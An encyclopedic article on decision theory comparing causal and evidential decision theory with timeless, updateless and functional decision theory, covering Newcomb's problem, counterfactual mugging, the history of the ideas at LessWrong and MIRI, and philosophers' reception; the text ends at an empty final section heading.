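# Logical decision theories: timeless, updateless and functional decision theory compared with causal and evidential decision theory

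## Causal and evidential decision theory, and the problem that divides them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. Logical decision theories tell an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of the computation it runs, both in itself and wherever else that computation runs or someone predicts its result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Nate Soares and others have developed them since 2009 as timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT). They are meant to replace causal and evidential decision theory, which philosophers have argued over for about fifty years.

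Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility when performing it is treated as evidence about the world. The two theories recommend the same act in most everyday choices, but they differ in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. Much of the argument for the logical theories also starts from that puzzle.

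### Expected utility

An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much an agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of −8. If she has fun instead, passing has a utility of 5 and failing has a utility of −2. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't.

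Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study. But suppose she had reasoned like this: "Either I will pass or I won't. If I'm going to pass, I'd rather have had the fun, and if I'm going to fail, I'd also rather have had the fun. So there is no point in studying." Her comparisons are correct and her conclusion is still a bad one, because studying changes how likely she is to pass. What she needs is the probability of passing *if* she studies, and the general formula for expected utility has that "if" built into it:

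EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o if a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the formula similarly and treat the competing theories as different readings of "if". They take the idea from the philosopher James Joyce, who proved in 1999 that agents whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will maximize a quantity of this form. His theorem covers both CDT and EDT, depending on how one interprets the probability. Proponents of CDT and EDT therefore agree on what outcomes are worth and on weighing them by probability.

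EDT takes P(o if a) to be the conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. CDT takes it to be the probability that *o* would come about if the agent did *a*. Both theories give the student the same answer, since studying is a sign of passing only because it helps the student pass.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor, which may be a being or a program, forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would two-box. The predictor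 has been right 99% of the time. Nothing she does now will change what is in the boxes. She knows all of this.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utility. An agent who follows EDT asks how likely the opaque box is to be full given each act. The chance is 99% given that she takes only the opaque box, since the predictor very probably foresaw that choice, and 1% given that she takes both.

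One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT recommends one box by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the larger figure as $999,000 at one point, but give it correctly when discussing FDT, which also recommends one box.) EDT would still recommend one box if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin toss, so long as the agent believes it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. With an accuracy of *q*, one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and both boxes are worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *q*, so one box is worth more whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005.

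An agent who follows CDT evaluates each act by what it would cause. Neither act would change the contents of the opaque box, so she must use the same probability *p* that the box is full when calculating the expected value of each act.

One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000 × p

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box, whatever *p* is. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

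### Conditioning and intervening

The two calculations rest on two different operations, and a causal graph makes the difference easy to see. A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Stripped to three nodes, the graph for Newcomb's problem is:

Act ← Predisposition → Opaque box

The agent's predisposition, meaning whatever the predictor studied about her, leads her to act as she does and also determines, through the prediction, what went into the opaque box. Her act has no causal effect on the box's contents.

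*Conditioning* on an act means treating it as something one has learned and revising every belief on which it bears. That includes beliefs about its causes. From "she takes one box" one can infer back up the arrow that she probably has a one-boxing predisposition, and then down the other arrow that the box is probably full. *Intervening* on an act means setting it by hand. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced an operator for this, written do(Act = one box). To apply it, one cuts the arrow that leads into the act, gives the act its new value, and recalculates only what lies downstream of it. The predisposition and the box lie elsewhere in the graph, so their probabilities stay where they were. With V for the utility that results, the two theories become:

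EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | Act = a)

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = a))

E is the expected value, or probability-weighted average. Under both rules the agent first conditions on anything she has observed, which makes no difference here because she sees no evidence about what the opaque box contains.

If the agent begins by thinking it equally likely that she will take one box or two, the probability is 0.495 that she takes one box and the opaque box is full, 0.495 that she takes both and it is empty, and 0.005 for each of the other two combinations. The overall chance of a full box is then 0.5. Conditioning on one-boxing raises it to 0.495 ÷ 0.5, or 0.99. Intervening leaves it at 0.5, which makes one box worth $500,000 and both worth $501,000. If she instead begins with only a 10% expectation of one-boxing, the overall chance of a full box drops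 to 0.108 and the causal values fall to $108,000 and $109,000, while the evidential values remain $990,000 and $11,000. An agent who has followed CDT's reasoning to its end, and so is nearly certain that she will take both, should put the chance of a full box near 1%. Her two options are then worth about $10,000 and $11,000, so she expects a poor result whichever she chooses.

The reason to prefer intervening to conditioning is that an act can be evidence of an outcome without causing it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a person who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If one *learned* that she had picked up the $1 bill, that would suggest she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *were* to pick it up as things stand, she would just be $99 worse off. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*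 (2024), Paul Weirich holds that a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them. He illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias, for which heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next but does not cause it.

Philosophers had versions of CDT well before Pearl had his graphs, and the theory does not depend on his notation. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of the conditional "if I were to do *a*, then *S* would be the case". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this proposal in 1978 and distinguished the causal theory from the evidential one. Such conditionals cause trouble when outcomes depend on chance. It may be neither true that a coin would land heads if I tossed it nor true that it would land tails, in which case the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one. David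 Lewis avoided this problem in 1981 by averaging over what he called dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. In Newcomb's problem two of them matter, "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". Their probabilities are the *p* and 1 − *p* of the causal calculation, so two-boxing again has a $1,000 advantage.

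### Dominance

A shorter argument for two-boxing uses no probabilities. One act dominates another if it is better in at least one state of the world and worse in none. In the payoff table above, two-boxing (the bottom row) pays $1,000 more than one-boxing (the top row) in each column, so two-boxing dominates. Nozick presented the problem as a clash between the principle of choosing a dominant act and the principle of maximizing expected utility, each of which had seemed beyond dispute.

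The student who talked herself out of studying also used a dominance argument, but a bad one, because dominance is a safe guide only where the states are independent of the acts. CDT requires causal independence, while EDT requires probabilistic independence. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's act but not probabilistically independent of it, because the act is strong evidence about them. Schwarz observes that each side can therefore accuse the other of something like the student's mistake. Followers of EDT can say that the two-boxer ignores how the probabilities of the states vary with her choice. Followers of CDT can reply that the one-boxer treats a sign of the million as a means of getting it.

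The dominance argument no longer applies if the states are redescribed as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". One box then yields $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, while both boxes yield $1,000 and $1,001,000 respectively, so neither option dominates. Weirich replies that dominance settles the matter if it applies under at least one accurate description of the problem, and that causal expected utility is the same under the new description. If the agent were to take both boxes, the prediction would be right just in case the predictor had forecast two-boxing, which has probability 1 − *p*. Calculated this way, the causal expected utility of taking both boxes is still $1,000 higher. This seems right as a defence of CDT, but it assumes that causal independence is the kind that matters, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that.

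Schwarz has a more vivid argument for taking both boxes. He supposes that a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would be better for you. Whether the box is full or empty, she will signal that you should take both, since that gets you an extra $1,000. You therefore already know her advice, and it would be odd to ignore a well-informed friend who wants you to do well. One-boxers have to say that it can be rational to act against what one knows a better-informed adviser would recommend. They reply that the agent's only goal is money, and that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

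The disagreement persists even if the predictor is perfect. Some philosophers hold that the choice is then simply between a million and a thousand, and Nozick favoured taking one box in that limiting case, although he otherwise favoured taking both. Howard Sobel disagreed, arguing that an agent who takes one box is certain to get her million but would still have done better by taking both.

### Who takes which side

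Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms all defend CDT and its two-box answer. Skyrms's version, from 1980, separates the factors an agent can influence from those she cannot. Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". When critics point out that one-boxers end up richer, defenders of CDT usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality.

Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work founded evidential decision theory (EDT). Its most prominent recent advocate is Arif Ahmed, who raised several objections to CDT in a 2014 book. In a line quoted in the dialogue *Newcomb University*, Ahmed says that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water wets and fire burns. Apart from the money, EDT has the advantage that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas philosophers still disagree about what causation is. Another advantage is that an act's evidential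 expected utility equals its desirability. Schwarz shows that this follows from an axiom in Jeffrey's theory, which determines how desirable a proposition is from the desirability of the ways it could be true. Followers of CDT therefore have to accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose an act that is, in this sense, less desirable than another available to her.

Some people who accept EDT take both boxes, though. Jeffrey later added a test called ratification, which an act passes only if it still looks best on the supposition that one has finally decided on it. Suppose the agent has decided on one box. The opaque box is then very probably full, and taking both would get her another $1,000, so her decision fails the test. A decision to take both boxes passes. Ellery Eells reached the same verdict with an argument known as the tickle defence. The predictor worked from the agent's beliefs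 and desires, which she knows by introspection. Once she has taken them into account, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT favours two boxes, just as CDT does.

The tickle defence works only for agents who know themselves well. Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, and Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know them without knowing how they produce her choice. Simon Huttegger, who refined this kind of defence in 2023, grants that the two theories can still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does, a condition that an expert predictor could plausibly meet.

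A related weakness of EDT is that the conditional probability P(o | a) is undefined when P(a) is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who is already certain she will take both boxes cannot calculate the value of taking one, so EDT leaves that option out and she takes both. CDT avoids this problem because intervening on an act does not require dividing by its probability. Isaac Levi made the stronger claim that a deliberating agent cannot assign probabilities to her own acts at all. Joyce replied that she may do so, but that CDT does not need her to.

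Nozick remarked in 1969 that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in 2020, when the latest large survey of them was conducted. Of those who answered, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one, while the rest were undecided or gave some other response (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Of the 1,785 participants, 1,071 answered, and the others skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

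Specialists are much less divided. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown by field on the forum LessWrong. With so few respondents, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is large. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find for *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*. Most of the polls of groups outside philosophy were closer to even, with a lean towards one box.

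## Who proposed the logical decision theories, and why

The logical decision theories came mostly from people outside academic philosophy. Wei Dai is a cryptographer and programmer, and Gary Drescher is a computer scientist. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI research organization that was still called the Singularity Institute when he developed his theory. Yudkowsky and Dai knew the philosophers' arguments about Newcomb's problem, but they wanted to know what decision procedure to write into a machine that can read and change its own program. Edge's profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* lists among his main concerns a decision theory for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code.

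### Before 2009

Drescher's book *Good and Real*, published in May 2006, contains a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, which errs 1% of the time, puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone whether she saw it full or empty. An agent who sees the million can apparently also take the $1,000 in the first box at no risk, but an agent who would do so will rarely see the million.

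Other people had reached parts of the same idea. In 1985 Douglas Hofstadter introduced "superrationality", the idea that equally rational players in a symmetrical game will all make the same choice and should therefore pick the one that is best if everyone makes it. Dai had been writing to mailing lists since the late 1990s about anthropic reasoning, which concerns what an observer should infer from her own existence and position, especially if she may have copies. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists an email of March 2006 that Dai later described as an early form of his theory. It also lists a 2007 blog post in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported on a procedure devised by Joshua Von Korff. An agent following this procedure takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in a problem where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. This matches neither CDT, which recommends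 smoking but also taking both boxes, nor standard EDT, which recommends taking one box but not smoking.

Yudkowsky argued for one-boxing in a January 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, but did not set out a theory. He later said he had also relied on his theory, without stating it, in several posts on free will.

### The exchange of 2009

In February 2009 Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong, where most of the early discussion took place. On 19 March Vladimir Nesov posted a problem there called counterfactual mugging. In the version with the sums Yudkowsky later used, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, provided it forecasts that she would hand over $1,000 after heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor explains the rules and asks her for $1,000. Before the toss, being an agent who pays has an expected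 value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs her $1,000.

On 20 July Yudkowsky announced that he had a new theory, but he did not explain it. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009) he claimed that it gave good answers in Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Parfit's hitchhiker. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he can tell from her face that she will pay him once they reach town. Yudkowsky said that writing up the theory would take a long series of posts and was not his highest priority. He wrote the post because someone in the Singularity Institute's summer programme had asked for AI safety research that other people could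 take over, and this was the only example he could think of.

Counterfactual mugging was one of the problems Yudkowsky could not solve. He was sure that the agent should pay, since an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. But under his timeless decision theory, she took into account that the coin had landed heads before she chose, and by then she could no longer win the million. He wanted her to decide as if she did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no general algorithm for that.

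Another puzzle came from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then offer an eighth each to the four outsiders and keep a quarter each. All six members of the new majority gain, but another pair can break up that deal in the same way, and the cycle never has to end. Hanson had used the example to suggest that AIs living under a constitution shared with humans could not hold together a conspiracy to change it. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that, and wanted a theory of what ideal agents would do.

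He also had no general treatment of agents who respond to one another's reasoning. TDT worked when the other party's behaviour depended only on the agent's own choice, as a Newcomb predictor's does, or when symmetry guaranteed that both would make the same choice. It gave no general answer when each party's choice depended on how the other's would vary with it.

A reader, evidently Dai, complained that this was like Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. On 13 August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai wrote that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he had combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its source code and to a string of data holding all its memories and observations, and which must return an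 output. Dai proposed that the algorithm work out what would follow from each possible output in every program its preferences cover. Because it does not first discard the possibilities that its observations seem to rule out, it pays in counterfactual mugging. The proposal was later named updateless decision theory, or UDT.

Dai left two large problems open. An agent cannot foresee all the mathematical consequences of its output, so he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to assign them probabilities. He also assumed that someone could translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

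Dai had asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't saved people a lot of guessing by saying earlier that TDT was mainly about uncertainty over the results of computations. Yudkowsky answered on 19 August 2009 with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In it he stated the rule that the logical theories share, which is to choose as though one controlled the output of one's computation wherever it runs. To make this precise, he proposed adding such outputs to causal graphs like Pearl's. He allowed that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems. He also claimed that TDT, properly set up, would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, but he listed only the theory's ingredients and worked through no cases, so readers could not check the figure. Drescher proposed his own theory, metacircular decision theory, in a comment the next day.

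### From posts to papers

In February 2010 Dai published a correction under which the agent chooses a whole policy at once instead of choosing an output separately for each observation. Later that year, Yudkowsky's manuscript of more than a hundred pages, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), supplied the diagrams and the decision procedure that he had only outlined on the forum. Yudkowsky also took up Nozick's 1969 challenge to one-boxers, which was to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases in which an inherited trait causes both an act and a disease. Nearly everyone agrees that in those cases it would be foolish to avoid the act in order to avoid the bad news.

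Yudkowsky's preliminary answer relied on CDT itself. If an agent who follows CDT can bind herself before the predictor examines her, she will bind herself to take one box, because doing so causes the predictor to put in the million. In the medical case, she has no reason to bind herself to avoid the harmless act, because doing so cannot change her genes. This establishes a difference between the cases, but it does not show that an agent who never bound herself should take one box, which was the point in dispute.

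Much of the work after 2010 took place on a private decision theory mailing list, where participants shared new test problems and Dai proposed another revision of UDT in 2011. MIRI opened a public forum for technical research in November 2014. The fullest statement of why AI developers would need a new decision theory also dates from that period.

### The argument from AI

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both then at MIRI, began with the limits of testing. They described an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm searched for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. On real hardware, the algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers. A machine more intelligent than its designers may also face situations they have not imagined. To be confident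 that it will choose well there, the designers need to know why its procedure leads to good choices. This first requires an exact definition of the best available choice, even if no computer could carry out the calculation.

That definition is hard to give because a deterministic program returns only one output in a given situation. To compare its options, one has to say what would happen if it returned something else. The method in CDT is to change the act and hold fixed everything the act does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein argued that this method is poorly suited to software, because others may use a program's source code to predict what it will do, and because the same program may be running on several machines.

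They illustrated the problem with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that follows CDT assigns some fixed probability *p* to the other cooperating.

Cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

It defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. Two copies of a program that cooperates with its copies would each get 2.

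The forecast need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an AI facing its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers do whatever they expect the AI to do, the AI averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 by defecting. Defenders of CDT will object to these averages just as they object to EDT's in Newcomb's problem, but this dispute concerns a situation that programmers could actually create.

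Soares and Fallenstein argued that if a machine were left to fix its own decision procedure, the result would depend on when it got the chance. An agent that follows CDT and expects to meet its copy would rewrite itself to cooperate before being copied, since the rewrite would cause both copies to cooperate. After the copying, the agent would see no reason to do so, because changing its own code would no longer change the copy's. Its preferences are the same at both times, so giving an AI the right preferences does not settle how it should choose.

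This is a good argument that designers need some account of what follows from a program's output, but it does not show that the logical theories give the right one. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that no one yet had a satisfactory formal version. They also considered the possibility that AI developers would need reliable rules of thumb before any such theory was ready.

Their paper separated two ideas in UDT. The first is to choose a policy before considering one's observations, for which they cited the philosophers David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham as well as Dai. The second is to treat a choice as determining what the algorithm returns wherever it runs. They said Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had discovered this second idea independently.

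### Functional decision theory

MIRI put forward functional decision theory (FDT) in two papers in 2017. Soares wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Benjamin Levinstein, an academic decision theorist, and MIRI announced it in March. Yudkowsky and Soares released the longer *Functional Decision Theory* in October. According to MIRI's *New paper: "Functional Decision Theory"* (2017), they had shortened early drafts of the longer paper considerably after several rounds of comments from philosophers, and the March paper grew out of material they cut.

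Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "an entirely new decision theory", but in the same overview they list Spohn, Meacham, Dai, Drescher, Gauthier and Yudkowsky's own manuscript as sources of similar ideas. They say their contribution is a single simple rule that does not need adjusting for each new problem. MIRI's March 2017 announcement, *New paper: "Cheating Death in Damascus"*, describes FDT as a generalization of UDT and the successor to TDT, which "made the mistake of conditioning on observations".

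By then people were using the name UDT for several different proposals. MIRI meant FDT to capture much of what these proposals had in common, while making fewer philosophical commitments and being easier to explain. MIRI's own researchers tended to hold further views. It thought certain versions of UDT were perhaps the best concrete theories for those views, but that no particular model was entirely satisfactory yet. FDT was therefore partly a new theory and partly a way of presenting existing ideas to philosophers.

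### How philosophers received it

Soares and Levinstein took *Cheating Death in Damascus* to the Formal Epistemology Workshop, and a revised version appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares 2020). The abstract of the 2017 version said that CDT and EDT "face fatal counterexamples". It also conceded that a full statement of FDT would require a theory of logical counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would hold if a computation gave a different output. The published abstract omits both the word "fatal" and the sentence about logical counterfactuals.

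Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the longer paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) to explain why the theory had trouble gaining a hearing among philosophers. One reason is that decision theorists have long accepted that irrational people can end up better off than rational ones. In one of Schwarz's examples, Stormy knows of an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmail. If Donald is rational, he will pay, since exposure would hurt him more than losing the hush money, and so she blackmails him. If she knew he was irrational enough to refuse, she would leave him alone. Someone who accepts such cases will not change her mind about rationality on learning that agents who follow FDT end up richer.

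Philosophers took FDT seriously enough to publish a paper on it in a leading journal, but that doesn't show they were persuaded. Most of the decision theorists who answered the 2020 survey still favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though the survey did not ask about FDT itself.

### Dai's doubts

Dai became one of the more sceptical voices. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (September 2023), he wrote that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented this line of work as uncovering new puzzles. He soon added that this criticism was probably unfair, since he did not recall objecting when MIRI sent him drafts. UDT had looked like an advance to him too in the early days, because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including anthropic reasoning, counterfactual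 mugging and Newcomb's problem.

Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and he listed seven difficulties. For example, UDT assumes that the agent has no selfish values, but humans seem to have them, and such values can set a person against her own copies. UDT also assumes that the agent can read its own source code and reason mathematically about which other agents' decisions are linked to its own. Humans cannot do that, and Dai saw no clear account of how they should reason about such links instead. UDT also relies on a definition of what would follow if the agent's algorithm gave a different output, and there was no agreed definition.

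Another item on his list goes back to the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* in 2009. In this example, two programs run TDT and you write a third. A random pair of the three will play a prisoner's dilemma that pays 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 6 to a lone defector, whose opponent gets nothing. The two TDT programs know your program's code but can't tell which opponent they are facing. If yours follows CDT, each TDT program expects (5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Your program defects and gets 6 whenever it plays, while a TDT program in its place would get only 5.

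Yudkowsky replied at the time that the case lay outside the class of problems TDT was meant to solve, because the other programs were responding to how the submitted program reached its choice. In 2023 a reader replied instead that it is always an advantage if others believe their choices are linked to yours and you know they are not. That explains why the CDT program does well, but Dai had asked on what basis one can call UDT an improvement if a CDT agent in such a population has good reason not to become more like a UDT agent.

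Researchers were still working on the theory. One commenter described working with a colleague to formalize a version of UDT that also sets aside what the agent has learned by calculation. Another, who was developing a mathematical framework called infra-Bayesianism, argued that the framework had made real progress on Dai's problems and supported the intuition behind UDT. Dai remained unconvinced and said most of the problems were wide open. When the second commenter summarized Dai's view as "UDT might have been a wrong turn entirely", Dai replied that this was a little stronger than he would put it, "but basically yes". He did not endorse CDT or EDT instead. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and moved to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

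In November 2025 Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make clearer to himself and to others concerned with AI risk. He included decision theory under philosophical problems and named UDT, his own theory, among the specific ideas that have problems, but did not explain those problems. He doubted that the relevant people would come to understand everything on the list, and suggested that future AI advisers might do better.

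## Dependence on a shared computation

CDT counts only an act's effects, while EDT counts everything the act is evidence for. The logical theories fall between the two, counting effects and also things like a copy's choice or a good forecast, which match the act because the same calculation underlies both. Their advice depends on exactly which things they count, and FDT specifies these with a relation called subjunctive dependence.

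### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

Suppose two calculators are working out 6288 + 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, though you may have imagined the number or a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit. The calculators agree because both are doing the same sum, which has only one answer, and not because either affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of relationship subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, meaning a rule that gives one fixed output for each input, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether such mathematical objects really exist, and say they mention them only to keep the explanation simple.

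They apply the same idea to Newcomb's problem. The predictor has a model of the agent, which may be a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the model is perfect and the agent is deterministic, both always arrive at the same choice, just as the calculators arrive at the same number. If the model is flawed, the connection is weaker but still exists.

Suppose a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays. If it had displayed a different number, she would have written a different number, so her note depends causally on the display. Yudkowsky and Soares say the note also depends subjunctively on the display. The calculator in Paris is pink, and by coincidence so is one in Tokyo. Buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo, so neither colour depends on the other.

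| | Do they match? | Subjunctive dependence? | Does one cause the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scribe's note and the display | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two calculators doing the same sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two calculators that are both pink | Yes | No | No |

Yudkowsky and Soares treat causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence, so subjunctive dependence is a broader relation that also covers cases like the two calculators. They introduce it by contrasting it with causal dependence and statistical correlation, which makes it sound like a third relation alongside those two. The scribe doesn't quite fit their definition, because she copies a number without adding anything up, so she and the calculator are not computing the same function. She meets only the looser test of whether one thing would have been different if the other had been.

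The pink calculators are an easy case because they match by chance. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking and cancer are reliably correlated because a lesion causes both. Yudkowsky and Soares still class this as mere correlation, because the cancer does not result from any computation of what the smoker will decide.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators can agree about a sum without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, so their example uses calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. These would also agree about the sum, although they have no shared inventor.

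### Dai's two kinds of consequence

Wei Dai had described much of this relation in 2009 in terms of programs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asked what follows if an AI's decision algorithm S, given input X, returns Y instead of Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y, and one can trace how this changes the rest of that program's run. Dai called these changes the computational consequences of the choice.

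Dai used the term "logical consequences" for a broader class. A program may never call S but still call a separately written subroutine that always returns the same output as S for the same input. Choosing an output for S then also settles what that subroutine returns. Dai included looser relations too, such as a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that matches S on only some inputs. A Newcomb predictor's prediction would be a computational consequence if the predictor runs the agent's own code, and a logical consequence if it reaches the same answer by a different method.

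Dai allowed the agent to be uncertain about all of this. In his program for counterfactual mugging, the AI has to examine the predictor's code and judge how accurate it is. It pays if choosing to pay makes a forecast of payment sufficiently more likely. He also treated the physical universe as one more program that calls S, so the ordinary effects of an act are what happens in that program after the call. He therefore needed no separate account of causation, but he left the hard part, judging which programs are related to S and how closely, to his "mathematical intuition subroutine".

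### Computation nodes in a causal graph

Yudkowsky instead added the shared computation to a causal graph. In *Timeless Decision Theory* he imagined one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, but have not done the multiplication. Someone you trust tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each a probability of 50%.

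Two working calculators won't disagree on the same calculation, so the probability that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168 is close to zero. An ordinary causal graph gives a much higher figure. It would show the factory that made both calculators, with arrows from the factory to the state of each calculator and from each state to a display. Under the standard rules for such graphs, the two displays are independent once you know the complete state of both calculators, because the factory affects the displays only through those states. If each display is equally likely to show either number, the probability of this disagreement would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

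Yudkowsky used bets to show that this matters. If you trusted the ordinary graph, you would pay 10 cents for a bet that wins $100 if the calculators disagree in that way, thinking it was worth $25. You would also refuse to pay $2 for a bet that wins $2.10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* the one on Neptune shows 669,168, because you would put the chance of winning at 75% and the bet's value at about $1.58. In fact, you are sure to win that bet as long as both calculators work.

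His solution was to add a node for the result of the multiplication:

Display in Mongolia ← Result of 678 × 987 → Display on Neptune

You can learn this node's value only from something that does the calculation, such as a third calculator or a pencil and paper. The factory stays in the graph and explains why the two calculators are set up the same way. But it can't explain why their displays remain correlated after you have checked the set-up, so a common cause is not enough. By contrast, if you knew everything about how someone had thrown a die, you could learn nothing more from any other event about how it would land.

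A reasoner who knew every consequence of her beliefs would already know the product, so she would not need the extra node. Yudkowsky therefore claimed only that our uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, not that arithmetic acts on the displays like a physical force.

Yudkowsky then proposed that an agent should also represent her own decision as the output of a computation. He argued that decisions have causes and that we predict other people's decisions all the time. For example, we expect someone to be more likely to bend down for a $50 bill than for a $1 bill. A follower of CDT could accept all of this, use the new graphs to make predictions, and still evaluate only what her physical act would cause. Yudkowsky acknowledged that using his diagrams does not commit anyone to his decision theory. The calculator example is a strong reason to include computations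 in the graph, but it does not settle whether an agent should treat one of them as hers to set.

### Types and tokens

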